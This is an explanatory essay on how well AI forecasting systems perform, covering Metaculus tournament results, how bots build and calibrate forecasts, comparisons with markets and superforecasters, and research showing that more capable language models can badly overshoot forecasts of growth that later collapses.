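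The Cup is weaker evidence than the paired tournaments because it has so few questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the number at about fifty and says luck plays a large part in any such contest. The individual rankings from the spring tournament give an idea of how much luck matters. With up to 99 questions, most Pros' average scores had a margin of error of six to eight points. With fifty questions, the margin would be around nine to eleven, while fewer than seven points separated first place from twelfth. A chart in Telling the Future shows that on 20 August, about two weeks before the summer Cup ended, AI systems were first, fourth and fifth.

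The number of entrants is misleading too. Metaculus (2026), a review of the company's own research, reports that one of its simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd among the only 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Cup points build up over time and across questions, so forecasters fall behind if they drop out or forget to update. Bots do neither unless they break. The Hindustan Times adds that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

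In the paired tournaments, Metaculus chooses the human team for its skill, selects the bots by their performance on separate questions, and tests a single average difference between the two, instead of taking the top scorer among hundreds of entrants. Astral Codex Ten claims that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters. The paired results support, with some uncertainty, the claim that teams of bots equal those forecasters, but not yet the claim that they beat them.

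### How an AI forecasting system works

Most bots follow a similar sequence of steps. The question about OpenAI's filing can serve as an example again, with invented probabilities.

The system first collects information, and may break the question into smaller ones, such as whether OpenAI has hired banks, what its executives have said about timing, and how long similar companies took to file. Metaculus's own simple bots run a single search, usually through a news service called AskNews. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research services in parallel and takes screenshots of web pages linked in the question's rules, according to its maker.

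Good research can greatly improve a forecast. One bot builder told Dhawka and colleagues about a question that depended on how many cities a certain website would list. His bot took a picture of the site's map, counted 29 dots, and found that the page had last changed in 2022 and that its author had since moved to another employer. Because an update seemed unlikely, the bot gave 29 a probability of 90%, and the forecast turned out well.

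The next step is to find a base rate. The bot that won in Q2 2025 wrote one report on how often similar events had happened and another on the details of the case. For the OpenAI question, the bot might find in the first report that about 12% of companies in a similar position file within the time allowed.

A language model then turns the research into a probability. Metaculus instructs its models to note the time left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one way each answer could come about. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Metaculus's bots repeat this step five times, because the same model gives somewhat different answers to the same prompt. Other builders use several models. If five forecasts are 6%, 9%, 10%, 14% and 35%, their mean is 14.8% and their median is 10%. Many builders prefer the median, because an outlier like the 35% may come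 from a misread article.

Some systems then correct for habitual errors in calibration. The usual method is Platt scaling:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

In this equation, p is the original probability and q is the corrected one. The builder fits a and b to the bot's earlier forecasts, using the values that would have given the best log score. An a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, which helps if the bot's forecasts have been too cautious, while an a below 1 pulls them towards 50%. A negative b lowers every probability, which helps if the bot's probabilities have been too high.

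For a forecast of 10%, ln(p/(1 − p)) is −2.197. With b at zero and a at 1.5, this becomes −3.296, which gives a corrected forecast of 3.6%. With a at 0.7, it becomes −1.538, which gives 17.7%. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two seasons, and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The gain on yes-or-no questions is substantial for a method that fits only two numbers, but it depends on the bot making the same kind of error on future questions as on past ones.

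Some bot builders cap their forecasts, for example at 3% and 97%. Suppose a bot wrongly thinks that an event has already happened and gives it 99.9%. If the event never happens, the bot has given the actual outcome 0.1% without the cap and 3% with it, so the cap raises its score by 340 points on Metaculus's logarithmic scale. When the bot is right, the cap lowers its score by only 2.9 points. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 116 of these near-certain forecasts is wrong. But it also stops the bot from giving a rare disaster a suitably low probability.

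### What successful builders have in common

Metaculus surveys bot builders after each season and compares their answers with their results. The *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* for autumn 2025 covered 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Bots that used more sources of research tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). Among the prize winners, scores also correlated with capping forecasts (0.48) and calculating base rates explicitly (0.38).

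The next survey did not bear out the autumn findings on capping and base rates. In spring 2026, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* tested 33 features on up to 42 bots, and the correlations for both were close to zero. Combining several forecasts had a slightly negative correlation (−0.19). The highest correlation was for using GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, to make the final forecast (0.42), followed by checking similar questions or markets (0.34), extracting data directly from web pages (0.33) and hours spent on development (0.32). Researching sub-questions had a lower correlation (0.24). None of the 33 correlations was significant after Metaculus allowed for the number of tests. The autumn figures for capping and base rates also came from a different group, as they covered only prize winners.

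These are all correlations, so they don't show that copying a feature would improve a bot. A builder who pays for the newest model may also spend more on research and fix mistakes sooner. When nearly everyone uses a technique, as they do with combining forecasts, a survey can hardly detect its benefit.

Metaculus's own bots are more informative because Metaculus gives them all the same prompt and mostly changes one thing at a time. In spring, it ran eight models both normally and with extra reasoning. The version with extra reasoning did better in all eight pairs. If the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times, but they were not entirely independent because every bot answered the same questions. Changing the search service made little consistent difference over several seasons.

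The system built around the model has become more important. The best of Metaculus's simple bots ranked second in Q2 2025, 14th in autumn 2025 and 18th in spring 2026. In autumn, the five best of the more elaborate systems beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus equates that lead with about nine months of progress in the underlying models, though choosing the top five after seeing the results must exaggerate the benefit.

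More elaborate systems do not always forecast better. One builder interviewed by Dhawka and colleagues combined 54 predictions from low, middle and high scenarios, and another weighted eight forecasts by the models' reported confidence. Both finished behind most of the others in the study, one of whom used a single model and no averaging. A builder near the top of the rankings said that whenever he tried something clever, it did worse than leaving the model alone. The study included only prize winners, so it can't show how often the same choices led to failure.

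### Mistakes in the logs

Many of the most damaging mistakes that bot builders describe have little to do with judgement. Metaculus mentions in its review that a leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of an error in the units. The same bot lost about 150 points by failing to answer ten other questions.

Builders also repeatedly report bots that mistake an open question for a settled one and give a near-certain forecast. One bot read a deadline of "May 25" as a day in an earlier year, so it treated a future event as past. Another was asked whether Google's share price would rise above a certain level. It found that the price had been above that level before and answered that yes was almost certain, although the question was about the future. Metaculus recommends an explicit check for this error.

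Other faults are harder to find because the bot still produces a plausible number. One builder's code sometimes inserted the wrong text into the prompt, and the model answered without any sign that something was missing. In another case, a change to the step that combined the forecasts made the model produce a new forecast without the research, which was much worse than the forecasts it was meant to combine.

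Builders mostly look for such faults by reading their bots' logs. They read a lot at first, but once the bot is running they usually check only forecasts that look strange or differ sharply from other people's. They may therefore miss a wrong forecast of 20%, though they would notice one of 99%. Testing on past questions is expensive, at a dollar or more per question for some bots, and the results may be unreliable if the bot finds the answers online.

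Tournaments average performance over hundreds of questions, so an occasional failure has little effect. The tenth-placed bot in spring finished with about 3,750 points, so an 80-point error would have made little difference to its result. A company that asks about one supplier relies on a single forecast, so it needs to know whether that forecast rests on a misread date.

### A five-month limit

The spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026, so no forecast in the tournament extended more than about five months ahead. Good Judgment made this point in July, when it still cited the Metaculus results as evidence of a large human lead. The same limit applies equally to the 2026 finding of parity.

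Some of what works in these tournaments may work only over short periods. Metaculus tells its models to give extra weight to things staying as they are, and in spring two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. That rule is much less useful to someone planning for 2050. The Cup is similarly limited, to about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

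## AI forecasts in markets, firms and government

Forecasting contests measure accuracy, but nobody has to act on the forecasts. Learning whether forecasts improve decisions requires studying people who used them. The clearest records come from markets, because a trader who acts on a bad probability loses money.

### The Financial Times test on interest rates

A committee of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, decides eight times a year whether to raise, cut or hold interest rates. Traders bet on the result through futures contracts, and CME FedWatch, a public tracker, converts the contracts' prices into probabilities. In July 2026, the Financial Times compared forecasts of these decisions since November 2024 from an AI system, the market and Good Judgment's superforecasters. The following account comes from Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' work and did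 well in the comparison.

The AI system was about as accurate as the market. It "relied heavily on market-based trackers", according to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, and its forecast a week before the September 2025 meeting started from FedWatch and Polymarket. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong. Models on ForecastBench also stayed close to the market prices in their prompts. An interest-rate forecast that stays this close to the market is almost useless to a decision maker, who can look up the tracker for free.

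Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. The Fed cut rates. If the market's figure was 92%, its Brier penalty was only 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained very little by being certain. Under the log score, their penalty would have been infinite if the Fed had held rates. One such success could come from good judgement or from a habit of rounding up.

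The superforecasters' longer record is better evidence. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports a calculation by Joel Suss, a Financial Times journalist, that they were on average 30% more accurate than the futures market in 2024–2025. An earlier article by Suss, quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, also rated them more accurate in 2023. Good Judgment's favourite example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank that year, when futures prices swung towards no further rate rises. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. A system that takes its forecast from market prices would have changed its forecast when prices swung.

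Beating the market on Fed rate decisions is hard. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which the outcome Kalshi traders thought most likely was right every time from 2022. A rival forecaster could therefore improve on the market only by giving the correct outcome a higher probability or by identifying it earlier.

The AI result came from a Financial Times backtest that controlled for the model's training cutoff. Any remaining leakage would have helped the AI system, so it can't explain why the system failed to beat the market. The small sample is a bigger problem, because the Fed held only about 14 scheduled meetings in the period, too few to rule out a modest edge for either the AI system or the market.

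### What trading profits show

The companies that sell AI forecasts can point to profits of their own. According to the Hindustan Times, the start-up FutureSearch began betting $100,000 on Kalshi in June 2026, choosing questions where its AI's forecast differed from the market price, and was up 6% by early September. One of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises.

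These reports are self-selected, since a founder whose AI lost money has little reason to mention it. The 6% gain could also easily be luck. A trader with no skill who places 100 separate even-money bets of $1,000 each will finish at least $6,000 ahead about three times in ten.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the $1.94 million. In a fair market, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into that sum. Kalshi and Polymarket have millions of users, and if a million people each staked everything on long shots, about 18 would succeed, but few people bet that way. Luck could hardly account for the result if the developer's AI made thousands of small bets, but the published accounts do not give the number of bets.

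Even a skilful trader may not have better judgement than the market. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems profit partly from speed and diligence. A person might spend hours finding a mispriced question and deciding what to bet, then be able to stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this on hundreds of markets a week. The Preseen developer said he could not repeat his return because his AI had already taken the easiest profits and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. A company deciding whether to build a factory isn't racing others to find mispriced bets.

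AI forecasts do less well in studies that compare them with market prices. Dominus found no ForecastBench entry that demonstrably beat an up-to-date price. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater was less accurate than the market price on heavily traded prediction markets. However, combining the system's forecast with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the forecast contained some information that the price did not.

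That result is consistent with real trading profits. A benchmark scores a system on every question, while a trader can bet only on the few where she has an advantage. The advantage can also look tiny in a Brier score. If a question has a true probability of 60% and the market price is 50%, the market's expected Brier score is only 0.01 worse than that of someone who knows the true probability. Yet a contract bought for 50 cents is worth 60 cents on average, an expected gain of 20% before fees. FutureSearch warns that a lasting difference of 0.01 often determines whether to buy or sell, but is hard to detect.

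The knowledge a model gains in training probably contributes little to these profits. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without a search tool or market prices. On the later questions, four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Answering every question with the base rate would have scored about 0.216. Even this small lead may be overstated. The later questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, but the training data of three of the four Claude models ran past that date and may have included some of the answers. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with market prices. Their results suggest that the trading companies depend heavily on research and fresh news.

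### Combining human and AI judgement

Companies have to choose between projects. To test this kind of choice, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked language models which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money and had all launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results.

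Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. Csaszar and colleagues used the results to rank the projects and checked each model's ranking against the money raised. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. Several other models exceeded 0.60. The human judges were 346 managers recruited online, who had the same information, and three investors with MBAs, who worked under supervision without technology. Their correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

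Thirty projects are a small sample, so a rough 95% interval for Gemini's score of 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.87. Gemini was also the best of many models, which somewhat inflates its score. Still, the draft paper reports that the differences between models and people were statistically significant. A bigger limitation is that the judges worked only from the information supplied, while a real investor can call the founders. Nobody in the study invested anything, and the test measured only how much the public would pledge, while an investor cares whether the company will make money.

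Csaszar and colleagues also combined human and AI judgements, and no combination beat the best model alone. In an earlier experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions* by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), 991 people made forecasts, and those with a capable AI assistant were more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. Both results can be true, because the 2024 experiment compared people who had better and worse help, while the venture tournament compared combined judgements with a model on its own.

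Suppose a model's forecasts are typically off by 10 percentage points and a manager's by 20, and that their errors are unrelated. The typical error of a simple average is

√(10² + 20²) / 2 = 11.2

The manager gains a great deal by averaging her forecast with the model's, since her typical error falls from 20 to 11.2. But the average is slightly worse than the model alone. If she instead gives the model a weight of 80% and herself 20%, the typical error is

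√((0.8 × 10)² + (0.2 × 20)²) = 8.9

The combined forecast beats both of them. Adding a weaker forecast can therefore improve a stronger one, as adding Bridgewater's system to the market price did, if the two make different mistakes and the weaker one gets a small enough weight. In this example, if the correlation between their errors is 0.5 or higher, giving the manager's forecast any positive weight won't improve on the model. The judges in the venture tournament may have had little to add because they had the same information as the models, and a manager who has visited the supplier's warehouse might add more.

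People using an AI at work don't usually calculate weights, and how they use it depends on its design. Csaszar and colleagues cite an experiment by Kanis and colleagues (2026) in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when they were short of time. They also cite Camuffo and colleagues (2026), who found that an AI tool's design affected whether users examined its advice critically or handed the task over to it.

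### Companies and governments as customers

AI forecasting companies say they already have customers in business and government. In *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, a co-founder of Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest to buy. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the British start-up Mantic, says customers use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. FutureSearch sees a market in medical research, where forecasts could help people choose which treatments to fund.

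All of this information comes from the sellers. The article doesn't name the American company, describe what the British government wanted to know, or report whether either of them changed a decision. Paying customers must expect some benefit, but organisations also buy forecasts to justify decisions they have already made. A company could provide better evidence by recording its intended choice before seeing each forecast. It could then compare the results of the choices it changed with those of similar choices made without a forecast.

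Some uses of AI forecasts are easier to check. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, published forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and Metaculus users, and included the AI systems' reasons. Readers can check the forecasts as the questions resolve, which will give evidence of their accuracy but not of whether they improve decisions.

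The main advantage of the AI systems is price. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch for the probability that a new project would help to halve the rate of respiratory infections in America by 2040. For $8, it gave an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources. Preseen estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because all three could be wrong in the same way and nobody will know until 2040.

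In *AI Can Predict the Future. Do We Let It?*, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, Financial Times columnist Tim Harford thinks that people who buy forecasts so easily miss out on the thinking, as they do when they have a language model write an essay. Scenario planning is useful partly because it brings experts and decision makers together to consider the unexpected. Harford also cites a finding by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation. These benefits give planners a good reason to make their own forecasts before they ask for the AI's, but only a weak reason to do without AI forecasts, especially on questions that nobody would otherwise have time to study.

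Governments also need someone to be accountable for the decision. At a 2026 conference covered in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?*, the security expert Juliette Kayyem said she wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with human judgement and responsibility after that.

### When a good probability changes nothing

Even an accurate forecast may not be enough for someone to decide what to do. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, argues in Telling the Future that a single probability is more useful to researchers studying accuracy than to people making choices, who also need to know why the event is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. He thinks AI could help because it can answer many such questions cheaply. For example, a company that learns of a 30% chance of a new regulation has little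 use for the number until someone works out how the company could respond.

Planners sometimes need to know how much a choice would change the chance of an event, not just how likely the event is. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI systems how likely America and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, which his movement was putting money and effort into securing. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He still supported the idea because he doubted that the systems were reliable on so unusual a question. But even someone who fully accepted the 1% could reasonably continue to fund the campaign, because a donor needs to know how much her money would raise the chance, and the forecasts didn't estimate that.

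Some forecasts don't change a decision because they fall on the same side of its threshold as what the decision maker already believed. The superforecasters put the chance of a September 2025 rate cut at 100%, compared with the market's 92%. That difference would change a choice only if its threshold lay between the two figures. A trader's threshold is close to the market price, so small improvements in a forecast can matter to her, but a family deciding whether to take out a mortgage would probably make the same choice at either figure. Trading profits are therefore a poor measure of how much the same forecasts would help other people.

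Decision theorists measure the benefit with the value of information:

value of a forecast = expected cost of the best choice without it − expected cost of the choices made with it

The company in the earlier example should pay £400,000 for a second supplier if the chance of losing £10 million is above 4%. If 3% of similar suppliers fail each year and the company knows nothing more, its best choice is to do nothing, at an expected cost of £300,000.

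Now an AI system offers a forecast. It gives a quarter of such suppliers a 9% chance of failure and the rest 1%, and it is well calibrated. If the forecast is 9%, the company pays £400,000. If it is 1%, the company does nothing, at an expected cost of £100,000. On average, the cost is

0.25 × £400,000 + 0.75 × £100,000 = £175,000

The forecast is therefore worth £125,000. Perfect foresight would be worth £288,000, because the company would pay for a second supplier only in the 3% of cases where it needed one. Compared with always answering 3%, the AI system improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0012, which would be very hard to detect in a contest.

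A slightly different forecast could be useless to the company. Suppose another system, also well calibrated, gives half the suppliers 3.6% and the other half 2.4%. Its forecasts separate riskier suppliers from safer ones, but both figures are below 4%, so the company never acts on them. The 9% forecast would be equally useless if a second supplier cost £1 million, which would raise the threshold to 10%, or if arranging one took longer than the first supplier took to fail.

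A bad forecast can do harm. Suppose the AI gives a quarter of the suppliers a 9% chance of failure, but they fail no more often than the others. The company then spends £400,000 in each of those cases to avoid an expected loss of £300,000, which leaves it £25,000 worse off on average across all suppliers than it would have been without the forecast.

In the original example, the forecast is worth £125,000, which would easily pay for a team of human superforecasters too. AI's lower price matters more for smaller decisions. If every sum were a hundred times smaller, the forecast would be worth £1,250, far less than the human team charges but well above the few dollars an AI forecast costs.

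## Forecasting growth that may suddenly stop

Deciding how many hospital beds to open for an outbreak requires a forecast of how many people will fall ill. ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions test this kind of forecasting only indirectly. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) of the Forecasting Research Institute tested it directly and found that, for some fast-growing quantities, more capable language models gave worse forecasts than less capable ones.

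### Scoring a range of outcomes

A forecaster can describe a range with quantiles. Her 90th percentile, or p90, is the value she thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. Merrill and colleagues asked each model for its p10, p25, p50 (the median), p75 and p90.

Quantile loss, also known as pinball loss, scores each of these numbers separately. For a quantile at level τ (0.9 for the p90), a forecast q and an outcome y:

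quantile loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at least q

quantile loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is less than q

A forecaster who gives a p90 loses 0.9 points for every unit by which the outcome exceeds it, but only 0.1 points for every unit by which the outcome falls short. She therefore does best by naming a value that she expects the outcome to exceed one time in ten.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range at once:

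CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

F(z) is the probability the forecast gives to an outcome of z or less, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome y was z or less and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome will be at most z, and the integral adds up these scores over every threshold z. Lower scores are better. The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, so unlike the Brier score it has no upper limit. Twice the average quantile loss is a good approximation to the CRPS.

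Suppose two forecasters, Lena and Tom, predict a region's weekly cases of a disease three months ahead, and the number turns out to be 600.

| Quantile | Lena's forecast | Lena's loss | Tom's forecast | Tom's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p10 | 200 | 40 | 300 | 30 |
| p25 | 300 | 75 | 500 | 25 |
| p50 | 500 | 50 | 2,000 | 700 |
| p75 | 800 | 50 | 8,000 | 1,850 |
| p90 | 1,200 | 60 | 30,000 | 2,940 |
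| Average | | 55 | | 1,109 |

In a contest on only whether there will be more than 500 cases, Lena's forecast is 50% and Tom's is 75%, so Tom wins, with a Brier score of 0.0625 against her 0.25. But his CRPS is about 2,218 and hers is about 110, because CRPS adds up the Brier penalties at every threshold. Tom's penalty at 8,000 cases is again only 0.0625, but he gets similar penalties at thousands of other thresholds that Lena thought cases would almost certainly not reach. A single outcome can't show that Tom was wrong to allow for 30,000 cases, but if he makes such forecasts hundreds of times and cases never rise that high, his average CRPS will be terrible.

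### A reversal in a simulated world

The first experiment, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. Software played 11 games. For each one, the models received a report of about 300 lines on the first 60 turns and forecast the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. No model could have memorised the results, and the forecasts could be scored without waiting years. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they had little trouble reading the reports.

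Merrill and colleagues compared 28 models on six quantities: a civilisation's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score. They ranked the models by average CRPS and by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard AI tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo was lowest on the index and Claude Opus 4.6 was highest. A positive correlation between the two rankings means that more capable models tended to forecast better.

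The correlation was +0.67 at turn 90 but fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, to −0.42 at turn 270 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). Yet on yes-or-no questions about turn 270, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of +0.56 across a slightly larger set of models.

The different question formats don't explain the contrast. Merrill and colleagues took the models' quantile forecasts for the four quantities that often fall and calculated the implied probability that each outcome would exceed a middling value. More capable models did better when scored on those probabilities (+0.50) but worse when the same forecasts were scored by CRPS (−0.51).

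The reversal appeared only for quantities that can collapse. In 91% of cases, a civilisation's treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak. At turn 270 the correlation was −0.46 for treasury, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for cities. It was positive for the number of technologies, which could only rise, and for the overall score. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. The correlation for the other three quantities that can collapse was −0.26, which could easily be chance.

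The 95% interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of games. Merrill and colleagues calculated it by resampling the models while keeping the questions fixed, so it shows only how much the result might change with other models. With only eleven games, an unusual run of wars could affect the result.

Most of the loss of accuracy came from the 90th percentile (p90) forecasts. The correlation between capability and p90 accuracy fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while the p10 showed no such change. The more capable models gave wider ranges, with upper ends that extended the early growth further.

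### Epidemics, straight lines and Llama

Freeciv quantities grow quickly and then sometimes collapse, and we can't tell from the game whether the growth or the collapse causes the trouble. Merrill and colleagues therefore simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The language models received 60 days of rising infections as an unlabeled list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In the simulation, a public health measure cut transmission at some point between day 70 and day 149. The correlation was −0.62.

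For comparison, they generated series that grew in a straight line and then dropped just as suddenly. The correlation on these series was +0.61. The appendices give +0.52 in one place and describe the result as null in another, but no version shows a reversal. When the drop was permanent, the correlation was +0.70. A sudden drop alone therefore does not put the more capable models at a disadvantage.

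Forecasters who extend accelerating growth can make very large errors. If 100 daily infections double every week for 210 days, they reach about 107 billion, more than the number of people alive. Extending a straight line over the same period can also produce a badly wrong forecast, but not one that is off by a factor of a billion. A weaker model that doesn't detect the doubling avoids the larger error.

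The experiment included no series in which accelerating growth continued, so it doesn't show how much a forecaster would gain by following a trend that holds. This gap matters to planners because they don't know in advance whether growth will continue.

Comparing models from different companies also leaves open what "capability" consists of. To separate two parts of it, Merrill and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each size came in a base version, which Meta had trained only to predict text, and an "instruct" version, which had further training to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This table gives the median CRPS for forecasts 210 steps ahead, on 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series without a crash:

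| | 70B base | 70B instruct | 405B base | 405B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 190 | 230 | 680 | 23,000 |
| Straight-line growth | 5.3 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Larger size and later training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the large instruct model, which combined them, did worst. Later training multiplied the CRPS by at least ten on 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The large instruct model's mean CRPS had 55 digits, so the averages are too extreme to be useful. At 16 days ahead, the four versions were still fairly close together.

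In this test the models continued a list of numbers without the chat format that Meta uses to train the instruct versions, which may have handicapped those versions. But they continued the straight lines about as well as the base versions did, so the handicap would have to apply only to fast growth. The comparison can't show which part of Meta's later training is responsible for the difference.

### Real outbreaks and prices

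The same pattern appeared in several sets of historical data, again as unlabelled numbers.

| Series | Sample | Forecast horizon | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices from 2006 | 19 American metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles cases, 1928–1962 | 1,339 seasons in individual states | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
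| Measles cases, 1928–1962 | the same seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the first three because they already knew that the growth had stopped. A forecaster who expects every boom to end would do well on such a sample, so it can't show how often capable models go wrong in ordinary use. The measles data are better because they include every usable season from the 35 years before the vaccine, whether severe or mild, although every measles season also ends.

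Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 on 50 recent American series and +0.22 on explosive epidemics from 1919 to 1951, but the second figure comes from only seven models, and neither differs clearly from zero. Merrill and colleagues had predicted that the effect would depend on the shape of the growth rather than on whether the series tracked a disease. They attribute the influenza result to outbreaks that overshoot much less than the worst measles outbreaks. This is plausible, but they give no threshold for overshoot, so someone with a new series can't tell in advance whether it will behave like measles or like influenza.

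The paper's title looks too strong given another result from the measles forecasts. Merrill and colleagues scored the 16-week forecasts on whether cases would exceed each of nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual cases. The more capable models did better at every threshold. Since the CRPS adds up the penalties at all possible thresholds, the reversal must come mostly from thresholds so high that cases almost never reached them.

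A few absurd forecasts are enough to give a more capable model a worse average score than a weaker one. Three models from the French company Mistral, which rank low in capability, had an average CRPS (a measure of forecast error) of around 400 on these forecasts, while several more capable models averaged over 100,000. A hospital that will open another ward if cases pass a plausible level would still have done better with a more capable model. But a hospital that orders supplies in proportion to the average forecast could have ordered far too much by using one.

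### When the model knows what it is forecasting

A forecaster who knows that the numbers are infections or house prices has good reason to expect a peak, so asking for a forecast of unlabelled numbers seems unfair. Merrill and colleagues tried several hints. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" didn't remove the reversal for COVID-19 (−0.60) or hyperinflation (−0.50), though it weakened it for house prices (−0.26).

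The effect of naming the subject varied widely. When the models were given the country and the starting date, the correlation for COVID-19 rose from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation for house prices also turned positive, rising by 0.86. It rose by 0.36 for measles and by 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, and didn't change for hyperinflation.

The improvements on COVID-19 and housing data are hard to interpret because of leakage. If the input reveals that the data come from a particular country in 2020, or an American city in 2005, the model may draw on a memorized outcome, and more capable models have probably memorized more. Memorized outcomes would not help a planner forecast a new outbreak.

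A better test of general knowledge used the measles data with one added sentence, which said that the numbers described a communicable disease but named no disease, place or year. The correlation rose from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks. Telling the model what the numbers describe is therefore worthwhile, though some of the problem may remain.

Hyperinflation is the strangest case because the models could clearly recall the history. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to each country's economy in the relevant years, 46 of 48 answers identified the crisis. In one forecast, based on Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989 and a short hint about the type of data, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)". It then wrote "But following the trend" and gave medians about seven million times higher than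 the actual result.

This single example does not show how often the problem occurs. It does show that a model can mention the right possibility in its written explanation while assigning it almost no probability in its forecast. A reader who checked only the explanation would have seen that it properly noted the risk of a break.

### Whether the models underrate danger

An upper range that is too high exaggerates the danger in an epidemic forecast. In a house-price forecast, it gives too much weight to the boom continuing, but the danger is a fall, which a forecaster warns of in the lower quantiles. The more capable models' lower quantiles were about as good as the other models', so the reversal doesn't show that they underestimate the risk of a fall more than the others do.

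As a group, however, the models underrated extreme outcomes in both directions. If a p90 is well calibrated, 10% of outcomes exceed it, but 79% did in the 16-week measles forecasts, as did 39% at turn 270 for the four Freeciv quantities that can collapse. More capable models came closer to 10%, but they sometimes overshot by enormous amounts, and those few misses dominated their average CRPS.

Collapse was also more common than the models forecast. Lee and colleagues report that at the two furthest horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the p10, when only a tenth should have. A treasurer who used that p10 as a bad case would have seen a worse result about half the time. Five quantiles give little information about still rarer events, such as a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

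### Reasoning and newer models

For the simulated epidemics and the historical data, Merrill and colleagues set the models to reason as little as possible before answering. The available evidence doesn't suggest that more reasoning would fix the problem. When they reran three leading models with extended reasoning on 300 measles series each, the correlation at 16 weeks moved only from −0.25 to −0.22. In Freeciv, 11 models reasoned by default, and the reversal among them was somewhat stronger (−0.56), though with so few models the result isn't significant.

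None of the models was used as part of a full AI forecasting system. Many such systems take the median of several forecasts, but this would not help if the model followed the trend every time.

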